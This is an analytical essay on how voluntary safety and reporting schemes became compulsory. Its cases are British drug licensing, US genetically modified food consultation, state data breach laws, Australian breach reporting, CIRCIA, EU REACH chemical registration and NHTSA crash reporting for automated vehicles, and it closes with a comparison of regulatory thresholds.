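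Companies probably obeyed partly because of the background threat. Wilson wrote that they knew the alternative was legislation, "the last thing they want". The National Health Service also gave the government leverage. Macmillan quoted an American doctor, Joseph Cooper, who thought the committee's sanctions worked largely because British doctors depended on the health service. If a company defied the committee, it risked doctors no longer prescribing its products.

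The committee did not normally name the drugs that companies had submitted, so the public could not tell whether a new medicine had been reviewed or what the reviewers had thought of it.

### Why Parliament changed a scheme that companies obeyed

Labour took office in October 1964 and Kenneth Robinson became health minister. In April 1966 the Labour MP Laurie Pavitt asked when Robinson would strengthen the committee's powers. Robinson replied that legislation was necessary and would come "when Parliamentary time permits". He added that the professions and industry were cooperating fully in the meantime (Hansard (1966)). The government published its plans in September 1967, and the Commons held its main debate on the Medicines Bill in February 1968.

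In that debate Robinson praised the voluntary scheme and did not argue that it was failing. He said that the bill would have been worse without the scheme's four years of experience. But he also quoted the committee's report for 1965, in which the committee said that its lack of powers had not hampered it, thanks to manufacturers' cooperation, but that it wanted its arrangements to have a permanent basis in law.

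Permanence mattered because the scheme depended on particular people. Nigel Fisher, an MP and a director of a group of drug companies, said it had worked very well mainly because of the "tact and wisdom" of Dunlop and a colleague. Fisher meant this as praise for the voluntary approach, but it is also a reason to doubt that it would have lasted under a less able chairman or with more combative company directors.

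A law would also apply to companies that had made no commitment, whereas the trade associations could speak only for their members. Ivor Richard, a Labour MP who raised the Pharmaceutical Society's concerns in the debate, welcomed the licensing provisions because they would bind every manufacturer. Macmillan, though he criticised the bill, accepted that legal powers would protect the public and the industry from "fly-by-night operations". Lord Taylor had made a similar objection in 1963.

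The bill did much more than make the committee's voluntary review compulsory. It covered veterinary medicines, labels and pharmacies, and required advertisements to match the terms of a drug's licence. It also required manufacturers and wholesalers to hold their own licences. The voluntary scheme had provided no regular inspection of drug factories, and companies' cooperation in submitting test results could not fill that gap.

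Much of the added complexity came from the power to refuse a licence. The committee could settle matters by telephone partly because a company was legally free to ignore its advice. Under the bill, a refusal would keep a product off the market, so the company needed a fair hearing. Before advising against a licence, the expert committee had to let the company state its case. If the advice went against it, the company had 28 days to ask for a hearing by a new Medicines Commission. After a final refusal, the company had six weeks to go to the High Court, which could quash the decision on legal grounds but could not grant the licence.

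Robinson wanted to keep the old informality despite these rules. Staff who served the expert committees would also handle licence applications, and he expected formal appeals to be rare. Macmillan replied that Parliament was passing the wording of the bill, and that the minister's good intentions would not bind his successors. He agreed that the existing arrangements should have legal force but thought this required something much simpler than 119 clauses.

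Outside Parliament, some critics saw no need for a law. The Spectator's 1970 article claimed that the committee had not made a single important mistake, cost a fraction of what the Americans spent and was about to disappear under committees and organisation charts. It blamed Robinson, who had attacked the voluntary scheme at the outset and, in the magazine's view, felt bound to stick to his position. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a Conservative government had announced the review of drug law in 1963 and the party supported legal powers in 1968. The article urged Joseph, a Conservative who had just taken over the department, to save money by dropping the change, but he went ahead with it.

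The committee's clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the committee had been reviewing drugs for less than seven years and disasters on the scale of thalidomide are rare. Wilson, who admired the scheme, thought no system of control available at the time would have been likely to stop thalidomide, because nobody was then looking for harm to unborn children. That is also a reason not to expect much more from a statutory body with the same scientific knowledge.

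The Medicines Act became law in October 1968, but licensing did not begin until 1 September 1971. The voluntary committee continued until the day before, so there was no period without review. Dunlop agreed to chair the new commission. About 36,000 products already on sale received automatic "licences of right", and in 1975 the government set up another committee to review them. Older drugs could therefore wait years for the full review that new ones needed from the start.

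### The cost of licensing

Licensing seems to have affected companies' behaviour at once. They made 554 submissions in the first eight months of 1971, about 69 a month, and 147 in the four months after licensing began, about 37 a month. Some had probably applied early to avoid the new procedure, since the year's total of 701 was close to the 714 of 1970. But the rate was still only about 36 a month in early 1972. The figures do not show whether companies had fewer new drugs to offer, were taking longer to prepare applications or had stopped submitting minor ones.

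Hartley and Maynard, economists at the University of York, tried to measure the Act's longer-term drawbacks. In 1980 they sent a questionnaire to 25 companies. The 16 that replied employed almost three quarters of the British industry's workforce. All 16 named longer development times as a major effect of the Act, and 13 ranked this effect first. Their estimates of the increase ranged from 20 to 300 per cent, with a median of about 75 per cent.

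One large company said that developing a drug took three years longer than before, and it blamed the Act for half of that: six months waiting for permission to begin clinical trials and twelve months waiting for a licence to sell. It attributed the rest to more sophisticated scientific methods. Companies also reported cutting their spending on basic research, by a median of about 30 per cent, and moving some clinical trials abroad. Only two companies listed greater patient safety among the Act's five main effects, and neither ranked it higher than fourth.

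These answers came from companies with a reason to complain. The publisher, the Office of Health Economics, was an industry foundation, and the main trade association chose some of the companies in the sample. Many respondents found it hard to separate the Act's effects from those of foreign regulation and of changes they would have made anyway. But the survey left out companies that had quit the industry since 1968, and if the Act drove any of them out, the survey understated its burden on the industry. The survey did not cover patients' views or any injuries that the Act prevented, so it cannot show whether the delays were worth it.

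The evidence supports the critics' prediction that licensing would be slower, but it gives less support to their view that Britain should have kept the voluntary scheme, a possible alternative that Hartley and Maynard discussed. Some of the delay came from how officials used the Act, and they could change that without repealing it. By January 1982, a new scheme of exemptions had substantially reduced the wait to start clinical trials.

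### Genetically modified foods in the United States

In a 1992 policy statement on genetically modified foods, the FDA recommended how developers should evaluate a new food and encouraged them to discuss the results with the agency before selling it. Consultations began in 1994. A developer sends the FDA a summary of its own scientific and regulatory assessment, and the agency evaluates the summary and replies by letter. The FDA publishes a list of completed consultations with its letter and final memorandum on each (FDA), so the public can learn more about a review than it could from the Dunlop committee.

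In January 2001 the FDA said that every genetically modified food and animal feed on the American market had been through a consultation, and that the process had worked well. But public meetings and written comments had shown considerable support for making it compulsory and more open (FDA).

FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), published on 18 January 2001, proposed a rule that would have required developers to submit information to the agency at least 120 days before selling a plant-based bioengineered food. Developers could still hold informal talks with the agency first. The food industry body FMI (2001) described the proposal as formalising the existing consultation. The rule would have made consultation compulsory, but the FDA stressed that it was not proposing to make developers obtain approval (BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001)).

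Groups that wanted stricter regulation were unimpressed. Rebecca Goldburg, a scientist at Environmental Defense, called the plan "watered down consumer protection". The consumer group CSPI thought the foods already on sale appeared safe, but it worried that many more crops might follow, and that a process adequate for insect-resistant maize might not be adequate for the later ones.

The comment period ended on 3 April 2001, and the FDA has never finalised the rule. In 2012 the agency's website still described it as a proposal (FDA). As of 2026, the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* lists the consultation programme alongside voluntary meetings for developers of genome-edited plants, which are altered using newer and more precise techniques. The agency has therefore extended the voluntary approach to a new technology without making the older scheme compulsory.

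High participation probably weakened the case for the rule. If developers were already consulting the agency, compulsion would have changed little, and supporters had less reason to fight for it, much as the theory of pre-emption predicts. The proposal also required only a notice, so groups that wanted a licence had little reason to campaign for it. The change of administration may have mattered too, since the FDA published the proposal two days before President Clinton left office. No statute set a deadline for finishing the rule, so the new administration could leave it alone without having to defend a decision to drop it.

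### Why the outcomes differed

| Arrangement | Duty to submit | Power to stop a sale | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| British committee, 1964–71 | None in law; trade bodies promised it | None in law; trade bodies promised obedience | Names of submitted drugs normally kept private |
| British licensing, from 1971 | Yes | Yes, by refusing a licence | Minister still deciding in 1972 |
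| American consultation, since 1994 | None | No licence to refuse | FDA's letter and final memorandum |
| American proposal of 2001 | Yes, 120 days before sale | No licence to refuse | FDA planned to make reviews more open |

Full participation alone cannot explain why the American scheme stayed voluntary, because the British scheme also had full participation. British ministers cited this cooperation as a reason to expect licensing to run smoothly. American officials had said their process worked well, which made it easy for their successors to leave it unchanged.

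Unlike the FDA, the British government had presented its voluntary scheme as a first step. Ministers announced the committee and the review of drug law on the same day, so a later government that kept the scheme unchanged would have had to explain why. The FDA proposed its rule more than eight years after the 1992 policy, by which time developers and officials had grown used to consultation. The memory of harm was also much stronger in Britain. Butler and another MP spoke about thalidomide in the 1968 debate, while supporters of the American rule had no comparable disaster to cite and worried mainly about future crops.

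These influences are hard to separate with only two cases. The form of government may also matter, since a British minister with a majority in the Commons can usually pass a bill, while the American rule had to survive a change of administration. The British promise also had no deadline, and more than eight years passed between the announcement of the scheme and the first day of licensing. But the promise did shape the argument in the meantime. When Pavitt questioned Robinson in 1966, he asked when the law would come rather than whether there should be one.

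## Starting with one state: data breach notification

British drug licensing needed an act of Parliament, but in a federal country a single state can make a practice compulsory and others can copy it. American data breach laws spread this way. They require organisations that lose control of personal information to tell the people affected, who can then cancel cards or watch for fraudulent accounts opened in their names. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one, although Congress never passed a general law.

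Companies had always been free to tell customers about a breach, but they seldom did. A California legislative committee, quoted in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003), thought embarrassment and fear of losing business usually kept them quiet. Some card issuers and telephone companies absorbed the fraud losses without telling the customer. No organised voluntary scheme existed, so California is only a loose example of a voluntary regime becoming mandatory. Australia is a closer one, because its regulator published voluntary guidance almost ten years before notification became compulsory.

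### The break-in at a state payroll database

On 5 April 2002 an intruder broke into a California government computer that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll details of about 265,000 state employees. The computer sat outside the data centre's firewall and lacked a security update. Staff noticed the break-in on 7 May, and a police task force told the centre not to report it during the investigation. Employees learned of it on 21 May, more than six weeks after it happened. The employees included all 120 members of the legislature and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers*, the governor.

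Legislators already had a bill on the subject before them, largely by chance. Joseph Simitian, who was a new member of the State Assembly at the time, later recounted in Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009) that he had been preparing a bill on website privacy policies and had left out breach notices as too ambitious. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. One suggested breach notices, and the other thought they would at least be useful as a bargaining chip. The bill passed the Assembly with 41 of 80 votes, the minimum needed.

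After the break-in, Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, wanted a bill of his own. He and Simitian agreed to put the notification duty into two identical bills, one in each chamber, to give it two chances of passing. Plural's *SB 1386* (2002) records that Peace's version passed the Assembly by 78 votes to 0 and the Senate by 39 to 0 that August. The break-in doesn't explain the whole increase from 41 votes, since Simitian's first bill also regulated privacy policies. But Simitian said it helped enormously that every legislator had just been a victim. It also helped that the duty covered state agencies, because Republicans who were wary of regulating business were happy to criticise the bureaucracy.

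### What the California law required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) covered computerised records that combined a person's name with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number and its password. An organisation had to tell affected California residents "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" if an unauthorised person had acquired their records, or if it reasonably believed so. Police could ask it to delay the notice. A company with its own notification procedure could keep using it if the timing was consistent with the law. Customers harmed by a violation could sue. Companies did not have to tell any government office, so the law produced no official count of breaches.

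The mutual fund industry's trade body told Peace that the bill would be expensive, cause false alarms and not reduce identity theft (Investment Company Institute's *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002)). Many businesses wanted a duty to notify people only when there was proof that someone had taken the data. The legislature refused because the first proof is often a fraud against one of the victims.

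The "reasonably believed" test had mixed effects on security. A company with good records of activity on its systems could sometimes show that an intruder had not reached personal information, and so avoid sending notices. But the law did not require companies to look for breaches, and Skinner pointed out that a company could delay the expense and embarrassment of notification by not looking.

The law also exempted encrypted data, which is scrambled so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could therefore avoid the duty to notify by protecting customers better. But the law did not say how strong the encryption had to be, and it did not clearly cover cases where a thief took both the data and the key. The legislature later narrowed the exemption, and the text published by Counsel Stack extends the duty to some breaches of encrypted data.

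The law affected companies far beyond California because it applied to anyone who "conducts business in California" and held data about the state's residents. It could cover a company that had no office there and held only one resident's record. Since many companies did not know where all their customers lived, lawyers advised them to notify everyone after a breach. One commentator predicted that the law could become "a de facto national disclosure policy".

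### The ChoicePoint breach

ChoicePoint, a company in Georgia, held about 19 billion public and private records and sold personal information to insurers, landlords and other businesses. In February 2005 it disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought data on about 145,000 people. ChoicePoint stressed that no one had hacked into its network, according to Insurance Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005).

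The company at first notified only the Californians, about 35,000 people. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *ChoicePoint* that the leak had occurred in October and that the company initially refused to notify anyone outside California because the law did not require it. Attorneys general from 19 states then pressed it to tell everyone, and by 21 February it said it had sent 144,778 notices. The prediction of a de facto national policy came true only after public pressure. No law required the company to notify about 110,000 of these people, who might have heard nothing if it had not had to tell the Californians.

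Other states could now see that their residents lacked the protection Californians had. A Georgia legislator proposed a similar law within days. By early April, 26 states were considering notification bills, many at the urging of their attorneys general, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). Chris Hoofnagle of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, thought other states were "a bit jealous". These states also had California's law to copy, and large companies that already had to notify Californians could notify everyone else relatively cheaply.

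LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank soon disclosed breaches too. By the end of October, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, had counted 80 breaches in eight months, affecting more than 50 million people. ChoicePoint later settled with the Federal Trade Commission for $15 million and with 44 attorneys general, who alleged that it had failed to protect the data adequately (Claims Journal (2007)). The notices had exposed a security failure that officials could punish under other laws.

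Forty-four states had a breach notification law by June 2009. The last two, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in March 2018, almost 15 years after California's took effect. States do not automatically copy even a popular law, and this one was easy to copy because it costs a company little until a breach happens.

### Why Congress never passed a general law

Members of Congress introduced almost twenty breach notification bills in 2005 and 2006. *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009) reports that three bills in each chamber got through committee, but none became a general law. Several committees could claim jurisdiction over the subject, and an attempt to reconcile two of the House bills failed.

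The main dispute was over preemption, which means replacing state laws with a federal one. As more states passed laws, companies increasingly wanted a federal law because they hoped to follow one set of rules. Consumer advocates feared that it would be weaker than the laws it replaced. Some federal bills, for example, would have required notice only if a breach created a "significant risk" of identity theft. A commentary published by TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company, argued that few companies would admit to such a risk, so few would send notices.

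The states' success made this dispute harder to settle. In 2005 even a weak federal law would have given most Americans a right they did not have. Once most states had passed their own laws, the same federal law could have taken rights away by overriding stricter state rules, while one that left those rules in place would have given companies little relief. There is now a similar dispute over state AI laws.

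Congress did act for particular groups. After a breach at the Department of Veterans Affairs exposed information on 26.5 million veterans, it passed a law for that department in 2006, and in 2009 it required notification for breaches of health records. Congress could pass these narrower laws without settling the rules for every industry.

The resulting patchwork is expensive mainly because companies have to work out their duties during an emergency. They must find out where each victim lives, then check whether that state's law covers the type of data, how soon notices are due and which officials to tell. Florida and Colorado give companies 30 days, while Texas allows 60 for notices to residents. Some states excuse a company from sending notices if misuse of the data is unlikely, but California has no such exception. A large company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, though it will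 then send some notices that the victims' own states do not require. Small companies spread the legal cost over fewer customers. Skinner also noticed that a company might have to collect more personal information than before to work out who was a Californian.

### Australia before and after compulsion

Australia's privacy regulator published voluntary guidance in August 2008 that encouraged organisations to report serious breaches to it and to the people affected. The same year, the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended making reporting compulsory. A 2013 bill lapsed before an election, and Parliament passed a law in February 2017. The law took effect on 22 February 2018. It requires most government agencies, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million, and some smaller businesses such as health providers to report breaches that are likely to cause serious harm.

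Because the same regulator received reports under both arrangements, its counts show how much companies had left out.

| Twelve months | Arrangement | Reports to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 to June 2017 | Voluntary | 114 |
| April 2018 to March 2019 | Mandatory | 964 |
| January to December 2024 | Mandatory | 1,113 |

Reports rose more than eightfold. A sudden wave of breaches is unlikely to explain the increase, because the quarterly counts in the first full year were 242, 245, 262 and 215, which shows no rapid growth. If serious breaches were about as common before the change as after it, the voluntary scheme had captured roughly 12 per cent of those that organisations would have reported under the law. Its share of all serious breaches may have been lower still, since some organisations probably still failed to detect or report breaches in 2018. But cautious lawyers may also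 have reported minor incidents that the law did not cover, which would make the voluntary scheme look worse than it was.

The jump is strong evidence that most serious breaches went unreported under the guidance, but it does not show that anyone's data became safer. If the law had made companies more careful, breaches might have fallen while reports rose. The later counts are just as ambiguous, because an increase could come from more attacks, better detection or greater willingness to report.

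### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Supporters expected the laws to let victims act before thieves used their data, and to prompt companies to improve their security so they could avoid sending embarrassing notices. Winn (2009) noted a report that New Zealand's privacy commissioner saw emerging evidence of such a deterrent effect on companies, but the report cited no data.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti tested the effect of these laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They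 estimated that a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

That is a modest benefit, and complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, partly because many victims never complain or never learn how a thief got their details. The data could understate the benefit if notices led more people to discover and report fraud, or if companies also notified people in states without a law, as ChoicePoint eventually did. The data could overstate it if states passed other protections at about the same time. In 2005, for example, 19 states were considering laws that would let people freeze their credit records, which blocks most new accounts in their names.

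*More Than a Suspect* (2020), by Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, used American data from 2005 to 2017 and also found that notification laws slightly reduced identity theft. Both results suggest that the trade body was wrong to predict no benefit, but they give little support to the idea that notices alone would solve the problem.

### A federal reporting law still waiting for its rule

Customers learn about stolen data from breach notices, but these notices do not give the government a full picture of attacks on hospitals, power companies and other essential services. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, after the Colonial Pipeline attack, to fill that gap. Covered companies will have to report a serious incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within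 24 hours of making it.

None of this binds companies until CISA finishes a rule that defines who must report and which incidents count. The act required CISA to propose the rule by 15 March 2024 and finish it within 18 months of publishing the proposal (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026)). CISA published the proposal in April 2024, about three weeks late. By August 2025 it had postponed the final rule to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025), and it missed that date too.

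The size of the task explains part of the delay. The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate quoted by Poireault. They include most organisations in 16 sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, and some of any size, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and less overlap with other reporting rules. For instance, about 72,000 defence contractors already report incidents to the Department of Defense. CISA planned more public meetings for March 2026 but had to postpone them because its parent department's funding lapsed (Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026)). It held them in June (Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026)).

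California avoided this kind of delay by writing the whole duty into a short statute with a start date nine months away. As a result, some of the wording was vague, such as the undefined encryption exemption, and companies and courts had to interpret it. Congress left the difficult definitions to CISA, which could consult industry, but set no consequence for missing the deadline. The 1984 hazardous waste law would have banned landfill disposal if the regulator was late, whereas companies remain free not to report while a reporting rule is late. Congress could have included a basic duty for the largest companies that would take effect if CISA missed its deadline.

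CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The text was not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* advised companies with remaining objections to request meetings with officials quickly. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 10 November. Some companies have separate reporting duties, as pipeline operators do under their security directives, but only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA under its general system. For everyone else, CISA introduced a more detailed voluntary form on 9 November, more than four and a half years after Congress voted to make reporting compulsory.

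## Setting the threshold and phasing in the duty: European chemicals and automated vehicles

Much of the argument over CISA's delayed reporting rule concerns which organisations it should cover. Any mandatory regime needs a threshold, and one that covers products already on sale also needs a timetable for bringing them in. The European Union based its threshold for chemicals on how much each company makes or imports, and gave some companies 11 years to comply. For automated vehicles, American regulators based the threshold mainly on how serious a crash is, and the duty began ten days after a company received the order.

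### Why Europe replaced its old chemicals rules

European law used to divide chemicals according to whether companies had declared them to be on the market in September 1981. A company had to test a newer chemical before selling more than 10 kilograms of it. The 100,106 older chemicals did not face the same requirements, although they made up more than 99 per cent of the volume on sale. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the authorities had selected only about 140 of them for full risk assessment and had finished few of the assessments.

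National authorities had to do this work themselves. They could make a company run further tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, much the same obstacle that the EPA had met in the United States. The rules also gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals instead of developing safer ones. The Commission therefore proposed one system for old and new substances, with a threshold of one tonne a year, which was stricter than before for old substances and looser for new ones.

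The Commission estimated that companies sold about 30,000 of the older substances in volumes above one tonne, so the threshold left out about 70,000. A threshold of ten tonnes would have left out roughly 20,000 more.

### Tonnage bands and deadlines

The European Union followed with *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH. Under an article headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or sell a covered substance in the EU without first registering it. The company must supply the data. The requirements depend on how many tonnes it makes or imports each year, and each higher tonnage band adds to those of the band below.

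| Tonnes a year per company | Examples of the data required | Deadline for existing substances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties; for new or suspect substances, also basic tests such as skin irritation and gene mutation in bacteria | 31 May 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | 28-day exposure study, screening for reproductive harm, short-term harm to fish | 31 May 2018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Proposals for longer tests, such as 90-day exposure and harm to unborn young | 31 May 2013 |
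| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the most demanding tests, such as a full study of reproduction | 30 November 2010 |

Suppose a company has made 8 tonnes of a solvent a year since the 1970s and nothing suggests that the solvent is hazardous. The company had until May 2018 to register it and needed to supply only its physical and chemical properties. If output then settles at 12 tonnes, the company must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) what extra information it needs, and it must cover the subjects in the second band. At 150 tonnes it must propose longer tests. ECHA decides whether these go ahead, partly to avoid unnecessary animal experiments. At 1,200 tonnes the company must also propose the tests in the top band.

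The timetable would have been different if the authorities had already classified the solvent as a carcinogen. REACH Online's *Specific provisions for phase-in substances* sets out an exception for substances known to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. Companies had to register these by the 2010 deadline if they made or imported one tonne or more a year. The exception corrected the main weakness of a volume threshold, but only for hazards already identified.

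The EU spread out the deadlines to avoid overloading companies and officials. It set the earliest deadlines for the largest volumes, so a company could keep selling an unclassified substance in small amounts until 2018 without registering it. The law exempts polymers until regulators find a practical way to identify the risky ones. Companies can also apply for a five-year exemption for substances they use in research and development.

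Every company that makes or imports a covered substance has to register it, and companies normally submit their hazard data together. This limits the free riding that was possible in the American testing Challenge, where one sponsor covered every company that made or imported a substance.

### Many registrations, weak data

REACH produced far more registrations than any voluntary scheme had. For the 2018 deadline alone, companies completed 32,515 registrations covering 10,708 substances, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* put the ten-year total at nearly 90,000, many of them for the same substances.

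The registrations were often incomplete. In 2016 ECHA made 183 new compliance checks, which led to 168 requests for missing information (Citeline, *ECHA Report*, 2017). In 2017 it checked 222 dossiers and asked for more information in 151 cases. The Food Packaging Forum (2018) reported that, over the first decade, ECHA found important safety information missing from the vast majority of the 1,952 registrations it had evaluated. The missing information was mostly about genetic damage, harm to reproduction and unborn young, and long-term harm to aquatic life.

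These rates probably overstate the problem across all dossiers, because ECHA concentrated on substances of potential concern. But companies have found many faults themselves through a voluntary programme for improving dossiers, run by CEFIC, the European chemical industry's trade association. Companies re-evaluated 2,514 dossiers in 2024 and had updated or would update about 73 per cent of them (Warmington 2025, *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report*).

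One likely reason is that ECHA accepts a registration after checking only that the dossier is complete. It examines the quality of the data later, and the company can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime. By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked just over 30 per cent of the substances registered before 2019 in volumes above 100 tonnes. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) reports 214 checks and 208 decisions in 2025. Almost all the companies that had left a joint submission to file their own data failed to comply.

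Late updates are also a problem for a law based on tonnage bands, because a company that does not report its growth stays in a lower band. ECHA's latest operating report still lists late updates and poor data quality as problems (SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026)).

Britain had to phase in the duty again after leaving the EU. It copied REACH into its own law but gave companies with existing EU registrations more time to submit the data. As a result, most dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* from HSE, the British regulator. HSE completed 13 compliance checks that year, all on substances without an earlier EU registration.

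### Voluntary safety reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began with a voluntary approach to automated driving. In September 2017 it listed 12 safety subjects and encouraged developers to publish a self-assessment covering them. Soon afterwards, Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that only Waymo, Google's sister company, had published one, and compared that assessment to marketing material.

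Twelve companies had published safety self-assessments by early 2019. Honda said it had no plan to publish one soon, while Toyota said it was still considering it. In August 2026 NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* listed 26 companies. The list leaves out some that published earlier, because the agency removes dead links. But NHTSA expects about 67 companies a year to report crashes involving automated driving systems, so participation still looks low after nine years. Each company chooses its own format, which makes the documents hard to compare.

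### The crash reporting order of 2021

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes. It used an existing statute that lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order replaced crash notifications that, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, had been limited and inconsistent between manufacturers. An older mandatory system collected reports only quarterly, and only if someone outside the company had made a claim or alleged a defect. The order left the self-assessments voluntary.

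The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which can steer and control speed but need a human driver to supervise them constantly. For both, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that rule, a company could avoid reporting a crash if its system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

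NHTSA loosened several thresholds in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Crash | Previous version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 1 day, update within 10 | Report within 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, automated driving system | 5 days | 5 days |
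| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 5 days | No report |
| Other crashes, automated driving system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |

If another car runs into a driverless taxi that has stopped in traffic and does $800 of damage to it, the taxi's operator no longer has to report the crash, provided nobody was injured, no airbag deployed and no vehicle was towed. If the taxi causes the same damage by hitting a parked car, the operator still has to report it the following month. NHTSA accepts that a stationary automated vehicle can contribute to a crash, for instance by stopping in a bad place, but its staff had found reports of minor collisions less useful for choosing investigations.

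NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defend the longer deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day limit, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also called NHTSA immediately about the worst crashes. These are good reasons for relaxing the deadline. But the calls are voluntary, and a company in dispute with the agency may be slower to make them.

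NHTSA estimates that the changes helped cut companies' reporting work by 39 per cent, from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. Much of this reduction involved little loss of information. For example, companies no longer have to report months without crashes, or send a second report of a crash that another company has already described. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports objected to the new exemptions and said the amendment did little about companies that under-report.

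The totals before and after June 2025 are not comparable, because a fall could reflect the narrower rules. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to complain. The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles travel, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system and rejects requests to add mileage.

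The current order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would come closer to making the self-assessments mandatory, since manufacturers would have to document a "safety case" for their vehicles. According to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also create a national repository of crash and mileage data. A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety about an earlier draft, warned that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA's order.

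### Four tests for a threshold

A good threshold is easy to measure, closely tied to the risk, hard to avoid and easy to revise. The table applies these tests to volume, severity and firm size, using Australia's turnover limit for data breach reporting as the example of firm size. Drafters can apply the same tests to the computing-power and capability thresholds proposed for AI models.

| Threshold | Ease of measurement | Closeness to the risk | Room for avoidance | Cost of revision |
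|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (REACH) | Easy: companies know their output | Weak: ignores how toxic a substance is | Stay just below a band or divide output between companies | High: needs new EU legislation |
| Severity (vehicle order) | Mixed: a hospital visit is clear, but the company may not hear of it | Close, but only after harm occurs | Collect less data and learn of fewer crashes | Low: NHTSA can amend its order |
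| Firm size (Australian breach law) | Easy: accounts show turnover | Weakest: says little about the product | Divide the business, unless the law counts related companies together | High: Parliament has to change the law |

NHTSA amended its order three times in four years without going to Congress, which let it correct a deadline that was doing little good. The drawback is that a new administration could have abolished the order just as easily. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports public speculation in early 2025 that this would happen. The tonnage bands in REACH are harder to correct, but also harder for a hostile official to remove.

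All three thresholds can miss a small firm with a dangerous product. Under REACH, a company that makes 900 kilograms a year of a potent new chemical does not have to register it. The EU can restrict a dangerous substance at any volume, but officials may not know that this one is dangerous, because no one had to test it. Ten companies that each import 900 kilograms would also avoid registration, though together they import nine tonnes.

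A severity threshold misses small firms until someone gets hurt. Suppose a start-up's vehicles have one serious crash every 200,000 miles on average and drive 5,000 miles a month. The company would average 0.3 serious crashes a year, and if crashes happen independently, there is a 74 per cent chance that it will have none to report in a given year. A competitor whose vehicles are ten times safer but drive two million miles a month would average 12. Anyone who only counted reports would investigate the safer company. Mileage figures would help, but a year without a serious crash would still be weak evidence that the start-up was safe.

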